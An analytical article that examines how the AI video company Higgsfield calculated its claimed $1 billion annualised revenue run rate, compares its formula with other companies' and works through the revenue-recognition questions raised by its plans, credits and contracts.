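# Higgsfield's $1 billion revenue run rate: how the four-week figure is calculated and how to judge it

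## What Higgsfield announced and what it sells

Higgsfield, a San Francisco company with roots in Kazakhstan, sells AI video and image generation, mostly to people who make advertising. In late September 2026, eighteen months after it opened its video platform, it said its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Bloomberg reported the claim and the calculation behind it, and other outlets repeated both. According to *Higgsfield’s $1 Billion Run Rate Comes With An Asterisk*, a summary in the advertising trade publication AdExchanger, the company multiplied its revenue from the past four weeks by 13. The result is what it would take in over 52 weeks if every four-week period matched the latest one.

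Alex Mashrabov, the chief executive, attributed the growth to advertisers, especially companies that sell directly to consumers. He described a "snowball effect" in which a business that sees AI-made ads pay for themselves keeps generating more of them. Higgsfield also said that business from corporate customers had grown tenfold since June. AdExchanger describes this as a tenfold rise in revenue, but in a press release a month later, Higgsfield (2026) wrote of revenue "under contract", which is money that customers have committed to pay, some of it for service still to come. Commitments can grow tenfold while sales grow much less, so the company's wording is the safer guide to its claim.

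Some outlets also blurred the $1 billion figure. The Kazakh technology site Profit.kz reported in its headline that Higgsfield had declared revenue of $1 billion (*Казахстанский «единорог» Higgsfield заявил о выручке в $1 млрд*). The article opens with an expectation of more than $1 billion a year if the current pace holds. Further down, it reports the company's own claim that its annual revenue pace had already passed $1 billion, and only this version fits the calculation. Higgsfield could not have earned $1 billion in any twelve months, since its pace at the start of the year was about $200 million.

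### Run rate, recognised revenue and ARR

A run rate, also called annualised revenue, is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a year. When a company grows quickly, its run rate is far higher than the revenue it has earned so far. Latka's *Higgsfield AI Revenue, Valuation & Funding (2026)*, a profile in a database of software companies, wrongly lists Higgsfield's January run rate of $200 million as its revenue for 2026.

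Recognised revenue is the revenue a company can record under accounting rules because it has delivered the service. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a one-year plan, the company receives the cash at once but records about $100 of revenue each month. Annual revenue in the ordinary sense is the total recognised over twelve months, and it appears at the top of a public company's accounts. A run rate can also be based on recognised revenue, but it uses only a few weeks of it.

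Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, originally meant the yearly value of a company's active subscriptions. A thousand customers on a $10 monthly plan give an ARR of $120,000, and one-off purchases don't count. AI startups and writers who cover them now often use the term for any run rate. SaaStr, a media business for software founders that published an interview with Mashrabov in mid-2026, calls the same $500 million both an "annualized revenue run rate" and "ARR" within a few paragraphs. The article discloses that SaaStr's fund is an early investor in Higgsfield. In that interview, Mashrabov multiplies by 12 rather than 13 and treats annual plans separately, so the company has not always described its method the same way.

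A good part of Higgsfield's sales are not subscriptions, so the looseness matters more for it than for a company that sells only subscriptions.

### From a selfie app to an advertising tool

Mashrabov's earlier startup, AI Factory, made the computer-vision technology behind Snapchat's face filters, and Snap bought it in 2019 for $166 million. He stayed at Snap for four years and ran its generative AI work. In October 2023 he co-founded Higgsfield with Mahi de Silva and Yerzat Dulat, an AI engineer from Kazakhstan who is now chief technology officer.

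Higgsfield's first product, Diffuse, was a mobile app released in April 2024 that turned selfies into short personalised videos. The company spent most of its early capital on consumer products like this one before Mashrabov concluded that AI could not yet keep consumers coming back. He later described the spending as tuition. Higgsfield then turned to professional creators and marketing teams, and at the end of March 2025 it opened the web platform that produces today's revenue.

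The platform first ran on Higgsfield's own video model. Within weeks, Mashrabov told SaaStr, the team saw that labs were releasing a new video model almost every week and that no single model would be best at everything. So Higgsfield became an aggregator, and a customer can now send one prompt to Google's Veo, the Chinese models Kling and Seedance, and Higgsfield's own models, then keep the best-looking result. Sacra's *Higgsfield*, a profile from a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, also lists image models from Google and OpenAI, as well as voice models. Some of these suppliers compete with Higgsfield through their own apps.

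Higgsfield's own contribution is mostly the layer on top, which includes named camera movements, such as a slow push towards the subject or a full circle around it, characters that stay the same from shot to shot, and storyboard tools. In Marketing Studio, the part aimed most directly at advertisers, a user picks an ad template, uploads a product photo or pastes the address of a product page, and gets back several versions of an ad to test against each other. Supercomputer, which Higgsfield launched in May 2026, is an agent, meaning software that carries out a chain of steps by itself. It can put finished ads straight into Meta's advertising system.

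Higgsfield has changed direction repeatedly. It first focused on camera controls, because creative directors were rejecting AI video in which nobody had decided where the camera should go. It then added one-click visual effects, which according to SaaStr took the run rate to $10 million in about six weeks. When Mashrabov noticed customers making whole commercials on the platform, he rebuilt the product around that, and in 2026 he rebuilt it again around agents. The product behind the September 2026 revenue figure therefore barely resembles the one customers were paying for in spring 2025.

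AI video appeals to advertisers because it is cheap. Asplund reports in *Alex Mashrabov, CEO of Higgsfield, on orchestrating AI video models* that broadcast-quality AI video costs about $500 a minute, compared with roughly $100,000 for conventional video. Mashrabov said in the same interview that some customers with marketing budgets above $100 million now generate 90% of their social media ads with AI. These figures come from a seller, but they explain why an advertiser might buy a lot of video in a short time.

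Customers spend credits each time they generate something, and better models and higher quality use more of them. In late 2025, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Pinterest for AI video*, a Basic plan cost $9 a month for 150 credits, a Pro plan $17 for 600, and a Creator plan $75 for 6,000. Plans are monthly or annual, and customers who run out of credits can buy more on demand. In November 2025 Higgsfield added team and enterprise plans with shared workspaces. SaaStr reports that the average customer spends around $1,000 a year and that about 40% of revenue comes from annual plans. According to Sacra's profile, subscriptions fell from more than 90% of revenue to just over 60% as customers bought more credits on demand.

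Sources differ on who these customers are. SaaStr attributes roughly 70% of revenue to agencies and says they were customers from early on. The Next Web's *Higgsfield raised $400mn at $5.4bn, four times its January valuation* (2026) reports that business customers accounted for less than a quarter of revenue in January 2026 and more than half by August. These accounts can both be true only if the two outlets count differently. Neither explains its categories, but one might count a small creative agency on a self-service plan as an agency and the other might count it as an individual creator. In a July LinkedIn post that Latka reproduces, the company also gives a 70% figure, but it is commercial advertising's share of all activity on the platform, not of revenue.

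### The run rate from 2025 to October 2026

In February 2026, Mashrabov told Axios (2026) that Higgsfield aimed to reach a $1 billion run rate by the end of the year. By Higgsfield's own count, it reached that target about three months early.

The company's earliest sizable revenue figure is a forecast Mashrabov gave at Nazarbayev University in Astana in September 2025. He expected annual revenue to exceed $50 million, as Sultanli (2025) reported in *Higgsfield AI becomes Kazakhstan’s first Unicorn with new investment*. The January 2026 funding announcement gave a run rate of $200 million, which Martechvibe's *Higgsfield Raises $130M, Valued at $1.3B* says had doubled from $100 million in about two months. In August, Higgsfield (2026) announced a run rate of $700 million in the press release for its largest funding round.

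| Date | Annualised revenue | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About $50 million (a forecast of annual revenue) | Mashrabov, in Sultanli |
| End of 2025 | $200 million | Higgsfield, in Martechvibe |
| Between February and April 2026 | $300 million | Mashrabov, in SaaStr |
| June 2026 | $500 million | Higgsfield, in Latka |
| August 2026 | $700 million | Higgsfield |
| September 2026 | More than $1 billion | Higgsfield, in AdExchanger |
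| End of October 2026 | $1.35 billion (outside estimate) | Sacra |

The $300 million figure has the least certain date. SaaStr says it spoke with Mashrabov about 60 days before the company crossed $500 million, which suggests April, but Higgsfield could have passed $300 million any time from February on. It is also unclear whether Higgsfield used the same formula for all its figures, since the multiplication by 13 is documented only for September.

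If the figures are comparable, growth sped up over the summer. The run rate rose by 40% in the roughly two months from June to August, then by more than 40% in about six weeks. Sacra's estimate of $1.35 billion implies a further 35% rise in the month or so after that. Sacra does not show how it arrived at this estimate, and Higgsfield has not confirmed it. In its 23 October press release, the company repeated the September figure and gave no newer one. It also said that its enterprise business was growing by more than 100% a month, but did not say how big that business was.

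The sources disagree most about late summer 2025. When Higgsfield announced the $700 million, several accounts compared it with a much smaller figure from a year earlier. ContentGrip's *Higgsfield raises US$400 million as AI video shifts toward enterprise marketing* gives $20 million, citing the Financial Times. Intel Capital, one of the company's new shareholders, also gives "roughly $20 million a year ago" in *Our Investment in Higgsfield AI*. Mashrabov's September 2025 forecast, however, was more than $50 million, and Latka lists $58 million for that month.

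Timing may explain most of the gap between $20 million and $50 million. Sacra estimated a run rate of $11 million in May 2025 and $100 million in November, or 44% growth a month. At that pace, the run rate would have been about $23 million in July, $33 million in August and $47 million in September. So $20 million fits the middle of the summer and $50 million fits the end of September, and either could loosely be called "a year ago". Mashrabov may instead have meant the money Higgsfield would earn over a year, not its run rate at the time, since Sultanli reports his forecast as one for annual revenue. Latka's number is little help in choosing between these explanations, because the same list has Higgsfield reaching $11 million in February 2025, before the platform opened. The starting figure matters because the rise to $700 million is 35-fold from $20 million but 14-fold from $50 million.

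The figures for January 2026 are closer. *Higgsfield at $230M ARR* (Asplund, 2026) gives Sacra's estimate of $230 million for the month, while the company said $200 million. The difference is about two weeks' growth for a business that had just doubled in two months.

### The funding rounds

Higgsfield's funding has grown along with these numbers. In April 2024 the company announced an $8 million seed round led by Menlo Ventures. In September 2025 Higgsfield (2025) announced a $50 million Series A led by GFT Ventures, and later that month Mashrabov said the company's valuation was above $1 billion. An $80 million extension in January 2026 brought the Series A to more than $130 million and valued Higgsfield at more than $1.3 billion, according to eWeek's *AI Video Startup Higgsfield Hits the Highs With $1.3B Valuation* (2026).

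By 1 July, Higgsfield was in talks for a much larger round, according to The Next Web (2026), and SaaStr put the valuation at $5 billion. The round closed in August at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Higgsfield raised $400 million from investors led by DST Global and including Goldman Sachs Alternatives, Tribe Capital and Intel Capital, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *Higgsfield’s valuation soars fourfold to US$5.4 billion in six months* (2026). Sacra puts total funding through that round at $538 million.

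Higgsfield tended to publish its run rate when it was raising money. It announced the $200 million figure with the January extension, the $500 million figure while negotiating with investors, the $700 million figure with the August round, and the $1 billion figure about a month before it raised more money. The timing does not make the figures wrong, since investors in a large round can usually ask to see the books. But Higgsfield chose when to measure its run rate, and a company raising money has a strong incentive to pick a good month.

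Higgsfield's latest investment came on 23 October 2026, when it extended the August round with money from the chipmaker NVIDIA and from TCV, an investment firm that has backed Netflix and Spotify. Higgsfield did not disclose the amount or a new valuation. It runs its platform on several generations of NVIDIA chips and plans to move to the next one, so some of what its customers pay goes to one of its investors.

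## Recomputing the figure from four weeks of sales

Dividing the $1 billion in the September calculation by 13 gives about $76.9 million in sales for the four weeks Higgsfield measured, or about $2.75 million a day. Both numbers are minimums, because the company said only that its run rate was above $1 billion.

If Higgsfield used the same formula in August, its $700 million run rate then meant about $53.8 million in sales over four weeks. The $300 million rise between the two announcements therefore reflects roughly $23 million in extra sales over a four-week period. That is a large increase in six weeks, but it is small enough that a few big customers or one successful promotion could supply much of it.

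Dividing the total by the number of customers gives a rough check. Profit.kz reports that Higgsfield had almost 1 million paying subscribers in September, so $1 billion a year means slightly more than $1,000 each. That matches the average of around $1,000 from Mashrabov's interview with SaaStr earlier in the year, but SaaStr also reported that average spending was nearly doubling every quarter. If that had continued, the average would have been about $2,000 by September, and a million subscribers would have brought in twice what Higgsfield announced. Either the doubling slowed or the two outlets were counting different groups of customers.

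An average of $1,000 a year is about $83 a month, more than the $75 that a Creator plan cost in late 2025. Most individual users probably pay much less than that, so large accounts and purchases of extra credits must raise the average.

### Why 13 and not 12

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, one day short of a normal year. At Higgsfield's pace, the missing day is worth about $2.7 million, too little to matter. A calendar month averages 30.4 days, so the right multiplier for a monthly figure is 12.

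The run rate will be wrong if the multiplier doesn't match the sales period. Multiplying four-week sales of $76.9 million by 12 gives $923 million, which is too low because twelve 28-day periods cover only 336 days. Multiplying calendar-month sales by 13 overstates the run rate. For example, a business that sells $83.3 million in an average calendar month is on pace for $1 billion a year, but multiplying by 13 gives $1.08 billion.

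Four weeks and a calendar month are easy to confuse because people call both "the last month". In the SaaStr interview, the interviewer suggests a shortcut and reports that Mashrabov agreed with it: a company with roughly $42 million of recognised revenue "this month" has a run rate of $500 million. That works for a calendar month, since 12 times $42 million is $504 million. If the $42 million came from four weeks, the run rate would be 13 times $42 million, or $546 million.

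A 28-day period has a practical advantage over a calendar month because it always contains four of each day of the week. August 2026 had 31 days but only 21 weekdays, while September had 30 days and 22 weekdays. If advertising teams generate most of their videos at work, comparing those two months would show some growth purely because of the calendar. A four-week period removes this effect, though the size of the effect is unknown because Higgsfield has not published its sales by day of the week.

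### Four published formulas

AdExchanger and Profit.kz both give the September formula as four weeks of sales multiplied by 13, but they may not be independent sources. AdExchanger cites Bloomberg, and Profit.kz cites the Kazakh business outlet Kursiv. Both accounts may come from the Bloomberg report.

Mashrabov described a more complicated formula to SaaStr a few months earlier. It adds one-twelfth of annual subscriptions to revenue from monthly subscriptions and the last four weeks of on-demand usage, then multiplies the sum by 12. He said the inputs were recognised revenue and excluded credits given away for marketing.

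Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, charges some customers for what they use and others a subscription. In May 2026, Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews reported that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies its monthly subscription revenue by 12, and adds the two results. Kwok cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and the software developer Willison (2026) quotes her report in a blog post. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) later described the same calculation from the company's amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public.

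Lovable, a Stockholm company whose AI tool builds software for people, used a simpler formula when it announced ARR of more than $100 million in 2025. According to *Svenska AI-raketens osäkra siffror ifrågasätts*, an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid, Lovable multiplied its gross revenue from monthly subscriptions over the previous 31 days by 12. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned the number, Lovable replied that the investment firm Accel had calculated it in a similar way while checking the company's finances before a funding round. Accel is also an investor in Higgsfield. Its use of the method shows that a professional investor accepted it, but Realtid points out that the industry has no standard for calculating ARR, so another investor could reasonably have asked for a different calculation.

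The table shows how much the choice of formula matters by applying three of the formulas to an invented business that sells exactly $1 billion a year at a constant daily pace. Annual plans bring in 40% of its revenue, monthly plans 20% and on-demand credits 40%, which is close to Higgsfield's own mix, going by the figures from SaaStr and Sacra. Amounts are in millions of dollars. For Anthropic's formula, the table assumes that annual plans count as one-twelfth of their yearly price each month.

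| Formula | Annual plans | Monthly plans | On-demand credits | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales over 365 days | 400.0 | 200.0 | 400.0 | 1,000.0 |
| Four weeks of all revenue × 13 (Higgsfield, September) | 398.9 | 199.5 | 398.9 | 997.3 |
| One sum × 12 (Mashrabov, in SaaStr) | 400.0 | 200.0 | 368.2 | 968.2 |
| Usage × 13, subscriptions × 12 (Anthropic) | 400.0 | 200.0 | 398.9 | 998.9 |

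The September formula leaves out only one day of sales a year, and Anthropic's leaves out that day only for on-demand sales. Mashrabov's formula gives the lowest figure, $968 million, because it multiplies four weeks of on-demand sales by 12. Annual plans contribute $33.3 million and monthly plans $16.7 million for a full month, while on-demand credits contribute $30.7 million for 28 days. The yearly total therefore leaves out 29 days of on-demand sales, or about $32 million. The gap is larger for companies that depend more on such sales, and a business that sold only on-demand credits would come out at $921 million. SaaStr was paraphrasing a conversation, though, and if Mashrabov said "four weeks" but meant a month, there is no gap.

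Lovable's formula covers only monthly subscriptions, so it would include just $200 million of the invented business's sales. The result would be $204 million, because twelve 31-day periods make 372 days, a week longer than a year. For Lovable, that extra week added about $2 million.

When sales are steady, the choice of multiplier hardly matters, because the three formulas in the table differ by about 3%. At the growth rate Higgsfield reported between August and September, its run rate would rise 3% in under four days.

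### Which formula Higgsfield used in September

The evidence for the September formula is fairly good, but it doesn't show how Higgsfield counted subscriptions in the four-week total. Profit.kz reports that the company scaled its current revenue pace to 12 months, which could describe either multiplier. ClawBeat's *Higgsfield Hit $1B in Annualized Revenue in 18 Months* (2026) reports that the company spreads annual subscriptions over 12 months and leaves out enterprise deals that have yet to start. But ClawBeat's page is an AI-generated summary of an article in The AI Corner, a newsletter, so it is weak support for an exact formula.

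ClawBeat's account and the multiplication by 13 can both be right. Higgsfield could spread the revenue from each annual plan evenly over the year, count only the part that falls within the 28-day window, and multiply the four-week total by 13. That method gives the $997 million in the table for the invented business.

Combining them wrongly would overstate the run rate. If Higgsfield totaled one-twelfth of each annual plan and a full month of monthly plans, as Mashrabov described in the interview, and then multiplied by 13 instead of 12, it would count 13 months of subscriptions. The invented business would then report $1.05 billion, and a company reporting exactly $1 billion would really have a run rate of about $953 million. Nothing suggests that Higgsfield did this. Even if it did, at its reported growth rate it would have passed a true $1 billion less than a week later.

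A change of formula between announcements would affect the growth rate a little more than the $1 billion milestone. Suppose Higgsfield calculated August's $700 million with Mashrabov's formula and September's $1 billion by multiplying four weeks of sales by 13. If its mix of sales matched the invented business's, the September method would have put August at about $721 million, and growth between the two announcements would be 39%, not 43%.

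These calculations assume the four-week revenue total is correct. If the company counted the full price of annual plans on the day customers paid, the error would be far larger than any in the table, and changing the multiplier would not correct it.

### What one unusual sale does to the figure

Real sales vary, and when they do, the length of the window affects the run rate much more than the multiplier does. Suppose a customer places a $10 million order for on-demand credits with the invented business, uses all of them within the four weeks, and never orders again. The business earns $1.01 billion that year. If it calculates its run rate while the order is in the window, it multiplies the $10 million by 13 along with its other sales and reports $1.127 billion.

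Annualising a full quarter instead, by multiplying thirteen weeks of sales by four, gives $1.037 billion, and the same order adds $40 million to that figure rather than $130 million. Four weeks after the order, the shorter window no longer includes it, and the four-week run rate drops by $130 million even though no regular customer has left.

The type of sale matters too. If the $10 million were for an annual plan, Mashrabov's formula would divide it by 12 and multiply it by 12, adding only $10 million to the run rate. The September formula would give almost the same answer if Higgsfield recognises the plan day by day. Spreading subscriptions this way keeps large annual contracts from inflating the run rate, but it doesn't smooth on-demand sales. If those make up 40% of Higgsfield's revenue, they brought in about $31 million of the $76.9 million, and a 10% rise or fall in them would move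 the run rate by $40 million.

If Higgsfield's regular sales supported a run rate of $900 million, it would have needed only $7.7 million of one-off revenue in the four weeks, a tenth of the four-week total, to report $1 billion. Higgsfield has not published a breakdown of those weeks, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contained anything unusual.

Promotions can distort the figure without adding any sales. Suppose a discount persuades customers of the invented business to buy and use $10 million of credits now instead of in the next four-week period. The run rate is then $1.127 billion during the promotion and $867 million in the period after it. Total sales over the eight weeks don't change, but a run rate published during the promotion is 30% higher than one published four weeks later.

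A price rise is different because it may last. If the invented business charges 10% more for on-demand credits and customers keep buying as many as before, its run rate rises by about $40 million within four weeks. But customers may take longer than that to react. If they later buy 10% fewer credits, on-demand revenue ends up 1% below where it started, and by then the company may already have announced the higher run rate.

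The launch of a popular video model could have a similar effect at Higgsfield. Customers spend credits trying out a new model, and some of them will lose interest. Sacra links the company's rising usage to longer clips, higher resolutions and projects with several shots, which sound like lasting changes in how people use the product. Four weeks of sales data isn't enough to distinguish those changes from short-lived interest in a new model.

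A run rate can change substantially in a month. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's rose from about $71 billion at the end of September 2026 to $81 billion at the end of October, or roughly 14%. That takes only about $0.8 billion of additional monthly sales. Annualising the company's revenue for the whole September quarter gives about $67.8 billion, and most of the difference between that and $81 billion comes from growth in October, after the quarter ended. Sales may stay at October's level, or October may just have been a strong month.

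Anthropic warns in its filing that its run rate can swing with holiday usage, has not been independently verified, and is not a forecast. Anthropic also expects the figure's growth to slow, possibly sharply. These warnings apply at least as well to Higgsfield, which is much smaller, so a single order can change its total by a larger percentage. As a private company, Higgsfield doesn't have to publish similar warnings.

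### The case for a short window

Higgsfield's revenue from autumn 2025 is a very poor guide to its current sales. The company had been selling its current type of product for only 18 months, and a year earlier it was perhaps a twentieth of its present size. AdExchanger criticises Higgsfield's method and prefers the year-on-year comparisons that public companies make, partly because they cancel out seasonal swings. That is sound advice for an established company.

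Even a quarterly figure can be out of date for a business that changes every month. A company might have sales of $54 million, $64 million and $77 million in three consecutive four-week periods, growing slightly more slowly than Higgsfield reported between August and September. Its latest four weeks give a run rate of $1 billion, while all twelve weeks give $845 million, roughly its run rate a month earlier. If the growth is real, the four-week figure is the better guide to how much computing capacity the company needs to buy, or how much business a supplier can expect from it.

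Now suppose that $10 million of the latest $77 million was a one-off order. Regular sales were $67 million, and the true run rate is about $870 million. The twelve-week figure of $845 million is much closer to that than the four-week figure of $1 billion. So neither window is always better, and a reader who sees only the final run rate can't tell which of the two situations applies.

Several consecutive four-week totals would make it much easier to tell lasting growth from a one-off order, which would raise one total and then drop out of the next. Higgsfield's announcements instead give single run rates, weeks or months apart.

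The closest thing to a follow-up is Sacra's estimate of a $1.35 billion run rate at the end of October, which implies about $104 million in sales over four weeks. Those weeks would not overlap with the ones behind the September announcement, so the estimate would not include any one-off sales from September. If it is right, September's high sales were not a one-time event. But if Sacra extrapolated from earlier growth, it would have reached a similar figure whether or not September's sales lasted.

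## Checking which sales count as revenue

Multiplying by 13 works only if the four-week total consists of revenue that Higgsfield earned in those four weeks. Mashrabov says it does, and SaaStr's interview reports that he counts "booked, recognized revenue" and rejects the shortcut of multiplying cash receipts by 12. That wording is from the interviewer, who is an investor in Higgsfield. It also mixes recognised revenue with "bookings", which usually means signed customer orders, but Mashrabov probably meant revenue recorded in the company's books.

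He also said that Higgsfield would probably start sharing dashboards from Stripe, its payment processor. It has not published any, and a payments dashboard would answer only part of the question, because payments include money for service the company still owes. Higgsfield's published customer terms state when it charges for a plan, when credits expire and who can get a refund. Readers can use them to work out how the company should count each kind of sale, but the terms don't show how it actually does so.

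The US standard for recognising revenue is ASC 606. The international standard differs only in minor ways, according to a brief from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants.

### Annual plans

Higgsfield bills its plans annually by default, which it acknowledges surprises customers who expect a monthly charge. It collects the whole year's price upfront (Higgsfield, 2026). Under ASC 606, as reproduced in Deloitte's *8.8 Customers’ Unexercised Rights*, the company first records that payment as a liability and recognizes it as revenue only as it provides the service.

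A customer who pays a year ahead for a plan at $39 a month, a price from an older Higgsfield list, pays $468. Spread over twelve months, the payment adds $39 to each month's revenue, and multiplying by 12 gives $468 again. If the company counted the full payment in the month it arrived, multiplying by 12 would give $5,616, twelve times what the customer pays in a year. By August 2026 the nearest plan was Max, at $492 a year, according to Segmind's *Higgsfield Credits Explained*, a blog post from a competitor.

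Across a whole company the error is smaller, because only some annual customers pay in any given month. If sales of annual plans are steady, about a twelfth of those customers pay each month, so payments roughly equal the revenue earned. When sales are growing, payments exceed the revenue earned. If sales of annual plans grow by 20% a month, about the average growth of Higgsfield's run rate between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the plans sold in the latest month are worth about 2.25 times the annual-plan revenue earned in that month. With annual plans at 40% of revenue, the share SaaStr reports, counting payments would inflate a true run rate of $1 billion to about $1.5 billion. A company that announced $1 billion on this basis would have a true run rate of about $670 million.

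A sale on annual plans during the four weeks would widen the gap further, and Higgsfield often discounts those plans. When Segmind checked in August, the pricing page advertised 58% off for annual billing, although no individual plan was reduced by that much.

This is the largest error a company like Higgsfield could make with its subscriptions, and the one Mashrabov has most clearly denied making. SaaStr and ClawBeat both report that he spreads the revenue from these plans over the year. He is the source for both accounts, so they show that he has been consistent but don't verify his claim.

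### Prepaid credits

Customers who use up their plan's credits can buy a Credit Pack or switch on Auto-Refill, which tops up the balance whenever it falls below a set level. Mashrabov called on-demand credits the trickiest part of the calculation. SaaStr's only explanation is that attribution gets fuzzy. Credits are also hard to account for because customers pay for them before using them and never use some of them.

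Accountants call the unused part breakage. If a company can predict breakage, ASC 606 lets it record the expected amount as revenue as customers use their other credits. In Deloitte's example, a shop sells $1,000 of gift certificates and expects that customers will never redeem $200 of them. When a customer redeems $40, the shop records $50 of revenue, made up of the $40 and a proportional $10 share of the breakage. A company that can't predict breakage has to wait until the chance that customers will use their remaining credits is remote. If the credits expire, it can record the revenue by the expiry date at the latest.

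The expiry rules therefore matter. Higgsfield's *How do credits work?* sets out the current rules, and the last column of the table below applies ASC 606 to them.

| Type of credit | When it expires | When the revenue arises |
|---|---|---|
| Included in a monthly plan | At the next paid renewal | During that month |
| Included in an annual plan | Every 30 days | During each 30-day period |
| Credit Pack or Auto-Refill | 90 days after purchase | As the customer uses it, plus expected breakage |
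| Promotional | On a date shown when issued | Never, if the customer paid nothing |

Plan credits resemble what the accounting firm PwC calls a take-or-pay arrangement, in which the customer pays the same amount however many units they take. Unused plan credits don't reduce Higgsfield's revenue, and once they expire the company owes nothing more for that period. Segmind estimates from conversations with solo users that most use between 30% and 60% of their allowance. If that is right, a good part of subscription revenue comes from credits that customers never use. That may affect whether those customers renew, but the revenue still counts as earned.

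Segmind also quotes a clause in the terms under which unused credits expire when a customer cancels their account. But Higgsfield's help page says purchased credits stay usable after cancellation until their 90 days are up. Both can be true if the clause refers to closing the account and the help page refers to cancelling a subscription, which leaves a free account open.

Counting a Credit Pack on the day of sale would overstate a growing company's run rate, but by much less than counting annual plans the same way. If customers used their packs an average of one month after buying them, and sales grew by 20% a month, revenue from packs would be 20% too high. If on-demand credits made up 40% of the total, the run rate would be 8% too high, or $80 million on a true $1 billion. The real delay is probably shorter than a month, because Higgsfield spends a customer's plan credits first, so people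 tend to buy packs when they have already run out, and Auto-Refill buys credits only when the balance is low.

A promotion that persuades customers to stock up on credits would distort the run rate more. If customers bought $10 million of packs in the four weeks and used $3 million, counting only the used credits would add $39 million to the run rate, ignoring breakage, while counting the whole sale would add $130 million. Mashrabov's formula refers to the last four weeks of on-demand "usage", which is the correct basis if SaaStr chose the word carefully.

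Estimating breakage also leaves some room for judgement. A company that expects 20% of the credits in its packs to go unused records $1.25 for every $1 of credits used. If only 5% go unused, the right amount is about $1.05. The 90-day limit means the company will soon learn the actual share, but it could announce a four-week run rate before then.

### Discounts and free credits

A discounted sale counts at the price the customer paid. On the day Segmind checked, the Max plan had a list price of $79 a month, a first-month offer of $59, and an annual price that worked out to $41 a month. An annual customer therefore brings in $492 a year. Counting that customer at the list price would give $948, which is 93% more. SaaStr's interviewer describes a worse version of this abuse, in which a startup sells at 80% off but records the full price, making its revenue look five times as large. Mashrabov's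 formula leaves out free marketing credits, but the interviewer does not report what he said about discounts on paid plans.

Free extras that come with a purchase are harder to classify. Certain plans include a one-time pool of free generations, and annual Pro customers got seven days of unlimited use of some video models. Customers pay for the plan partly to get these extras, so its price may have to be divided between the extras and the monthly credits. In one of Deloitte's examples, a seller assigns $20 of a $100 sale to loyalty points that come with the product.

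This can make the run rate misleading even when the accounting is correct. Suppose Higgsfield assigned $48 of a $216 annual Pro plan to the unlimited week. In the first four weeks it would properly recognise that $48 plus about $13 for ordinary service. Multiplying the total by 13 would give about $790 a year from a customer who pays $216, because the calculation treats the one-week extra as if it recurred every four weeks. Dividing the plan's price by 12, as Mashrabov says he does, avoids the problem.

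### Refunds and disputed charges

A company can't count money it expects to refund as revenue. Higgsfield should have few ordinary refunds because its terms are narrow. According to Higgsfield's *How do I request a refund?*, customers can get a refund only within seven days of an initial purchase and only if they haven't used any credits, and Higgsfield may deduct a service fee of up to 6% of the refund. Renewals are not refundable. Consumers in the EU and UK have a legal right to withdraw within 14 days, but they lose it once they use credits or other digital content.

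If the company recognises revenue day by day, it has to reverse only about $9 when a customer gets a refund on the seventh day of a $468 plan. If it counted the whole payment at once and multiplied by 12, that customer would add $5,616 to a run rate published before the refund.

Disputed charges take longer to appear, because a customer may ask their bank to reverse a payment weeks after the company has announced its figure. Customers may do this because the refund terms are strict, or because they were charged for a year when they expected to pay monthly. Banks also reverse payments made with stolen cards, and SaaStr mentions anti-fraud work as one reason Higgsfield had to enlarge its engineering team. If banks later reversed 2% of the sales in the four-week period and Higgsfield had made no allowance for it, the run rate would be about $20 million too high. Higgsfield has published no refund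 or dispute rate, and SaaStr's account of the formula doesn't mention refunds or disputes. Disputes would have to be extraordinarily common to distort the run rate as much as miscounted annual plans could.

### Revenue under contract

Higgsfield reports tenfold growth since June in commitments from business customers, not in sales. If an agency that spends $100,000 a month and renews monthly signs a two-year agreement at the same rate, the amount under contract rises from $100,000 to $2.4 million, but monthly sales don't change. Under ASC 606, Higgsfield records no revenue when the agency signs, then records $100,000 for each month of service.

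Higgsfield has not published the amount under contract in June or since, and it has not said whether it counts the full length of each agreement or only the first year. A tenfold rise would matter to a company of this size if it started from $50 million, but would hardly matter if it started from $2 million.

The company's other figures suggest that the tenfold rise can't refer to all its sales to businesses. The Next Web reported that business customers accounted for more than half of revenue by August, when the run rate was $700 million. If they made up half of September's $1 billion and their spending had grown tenfold since June, they would have been spending $50 million a year in June, out of a total of $500 million. Everyone else's spending would then have fallen from $450 million a year in June to less than $350 million in August, a steep fall while total revenue was growing rapidly.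 The company much more likely started with a small number of signed contracts.

The tenfold figure may also have been out of date by October. Higgsfield first gave it in late September and repeated it in a press release on 23 October, where it also said its enterprise business was growing by more than 100% a month. A business that doubles every month grows tenfold in a little over three months, which fits June to September. After nearly another month of doubling, the figure should have been close to twentyfold. Either Higgsfield reused the September number, or the two growth rates measure different things.

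Higgsfield leaves unstarted contracts out of its run rate and counts only live, current revenue, according to ClawBeat's AI-generated summary of Mashrabov's October interview with The AI Corner. If so, none of this affects the $1 billion. That is the correct treatment, but the word "live" doesn't make clear how Higgsfield counts contracts that start small and grow. A customer might pay $20,000 a month at first and $200,000 a month by the end of the year. At first, current sales would give a run rate of $240,000, but some startups would count the contract at its eventual rate of $2.4 million.

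### Gross or net

Many of the videos Higgsfield sells are generated by models owned by Google, ByteDance, Kling and others. Suppose a customer spends $1 of credits on a video and Higgsfield pays the model's owner 60 cents. If Higgsfield provides the video itself, accountants call it a principal, and it records the full $1 as revenue and the 60 cents as a cost. If it arranges for someone else to provide the video, it is an agent and records only the 40 cents it keeps as revenue. Profit is the same in both cases, but Deloitte's *10.1 General Considerations* notes that the choice can change revenue significantly and requires judgement.

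The test is whether the company controls the service before the customer receives it. The rule, which PwC reproduces, lists three signs of control: the company is primarily responsible for delivering what it promised, it bears the risk of buying something it may not be able to sell, and it can set the price. A company can also have control if it directs a supplier to work on its behalf or combines the supplier's work with its own to make something new.

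The rule gives two contrasting examples. In the first, a website lets shoppers buy from suppliers who set their own prices and ship the goods themselves. The website keeps a 10% commission and has no further duty to the customer, so it is an agent. In the second, a company sells office maintenance and hires contractors to do it. The company is a principal because it agrees on the price with the customer, is responsible for the quality of the work, and must pay the contractor even if the customer never pays.

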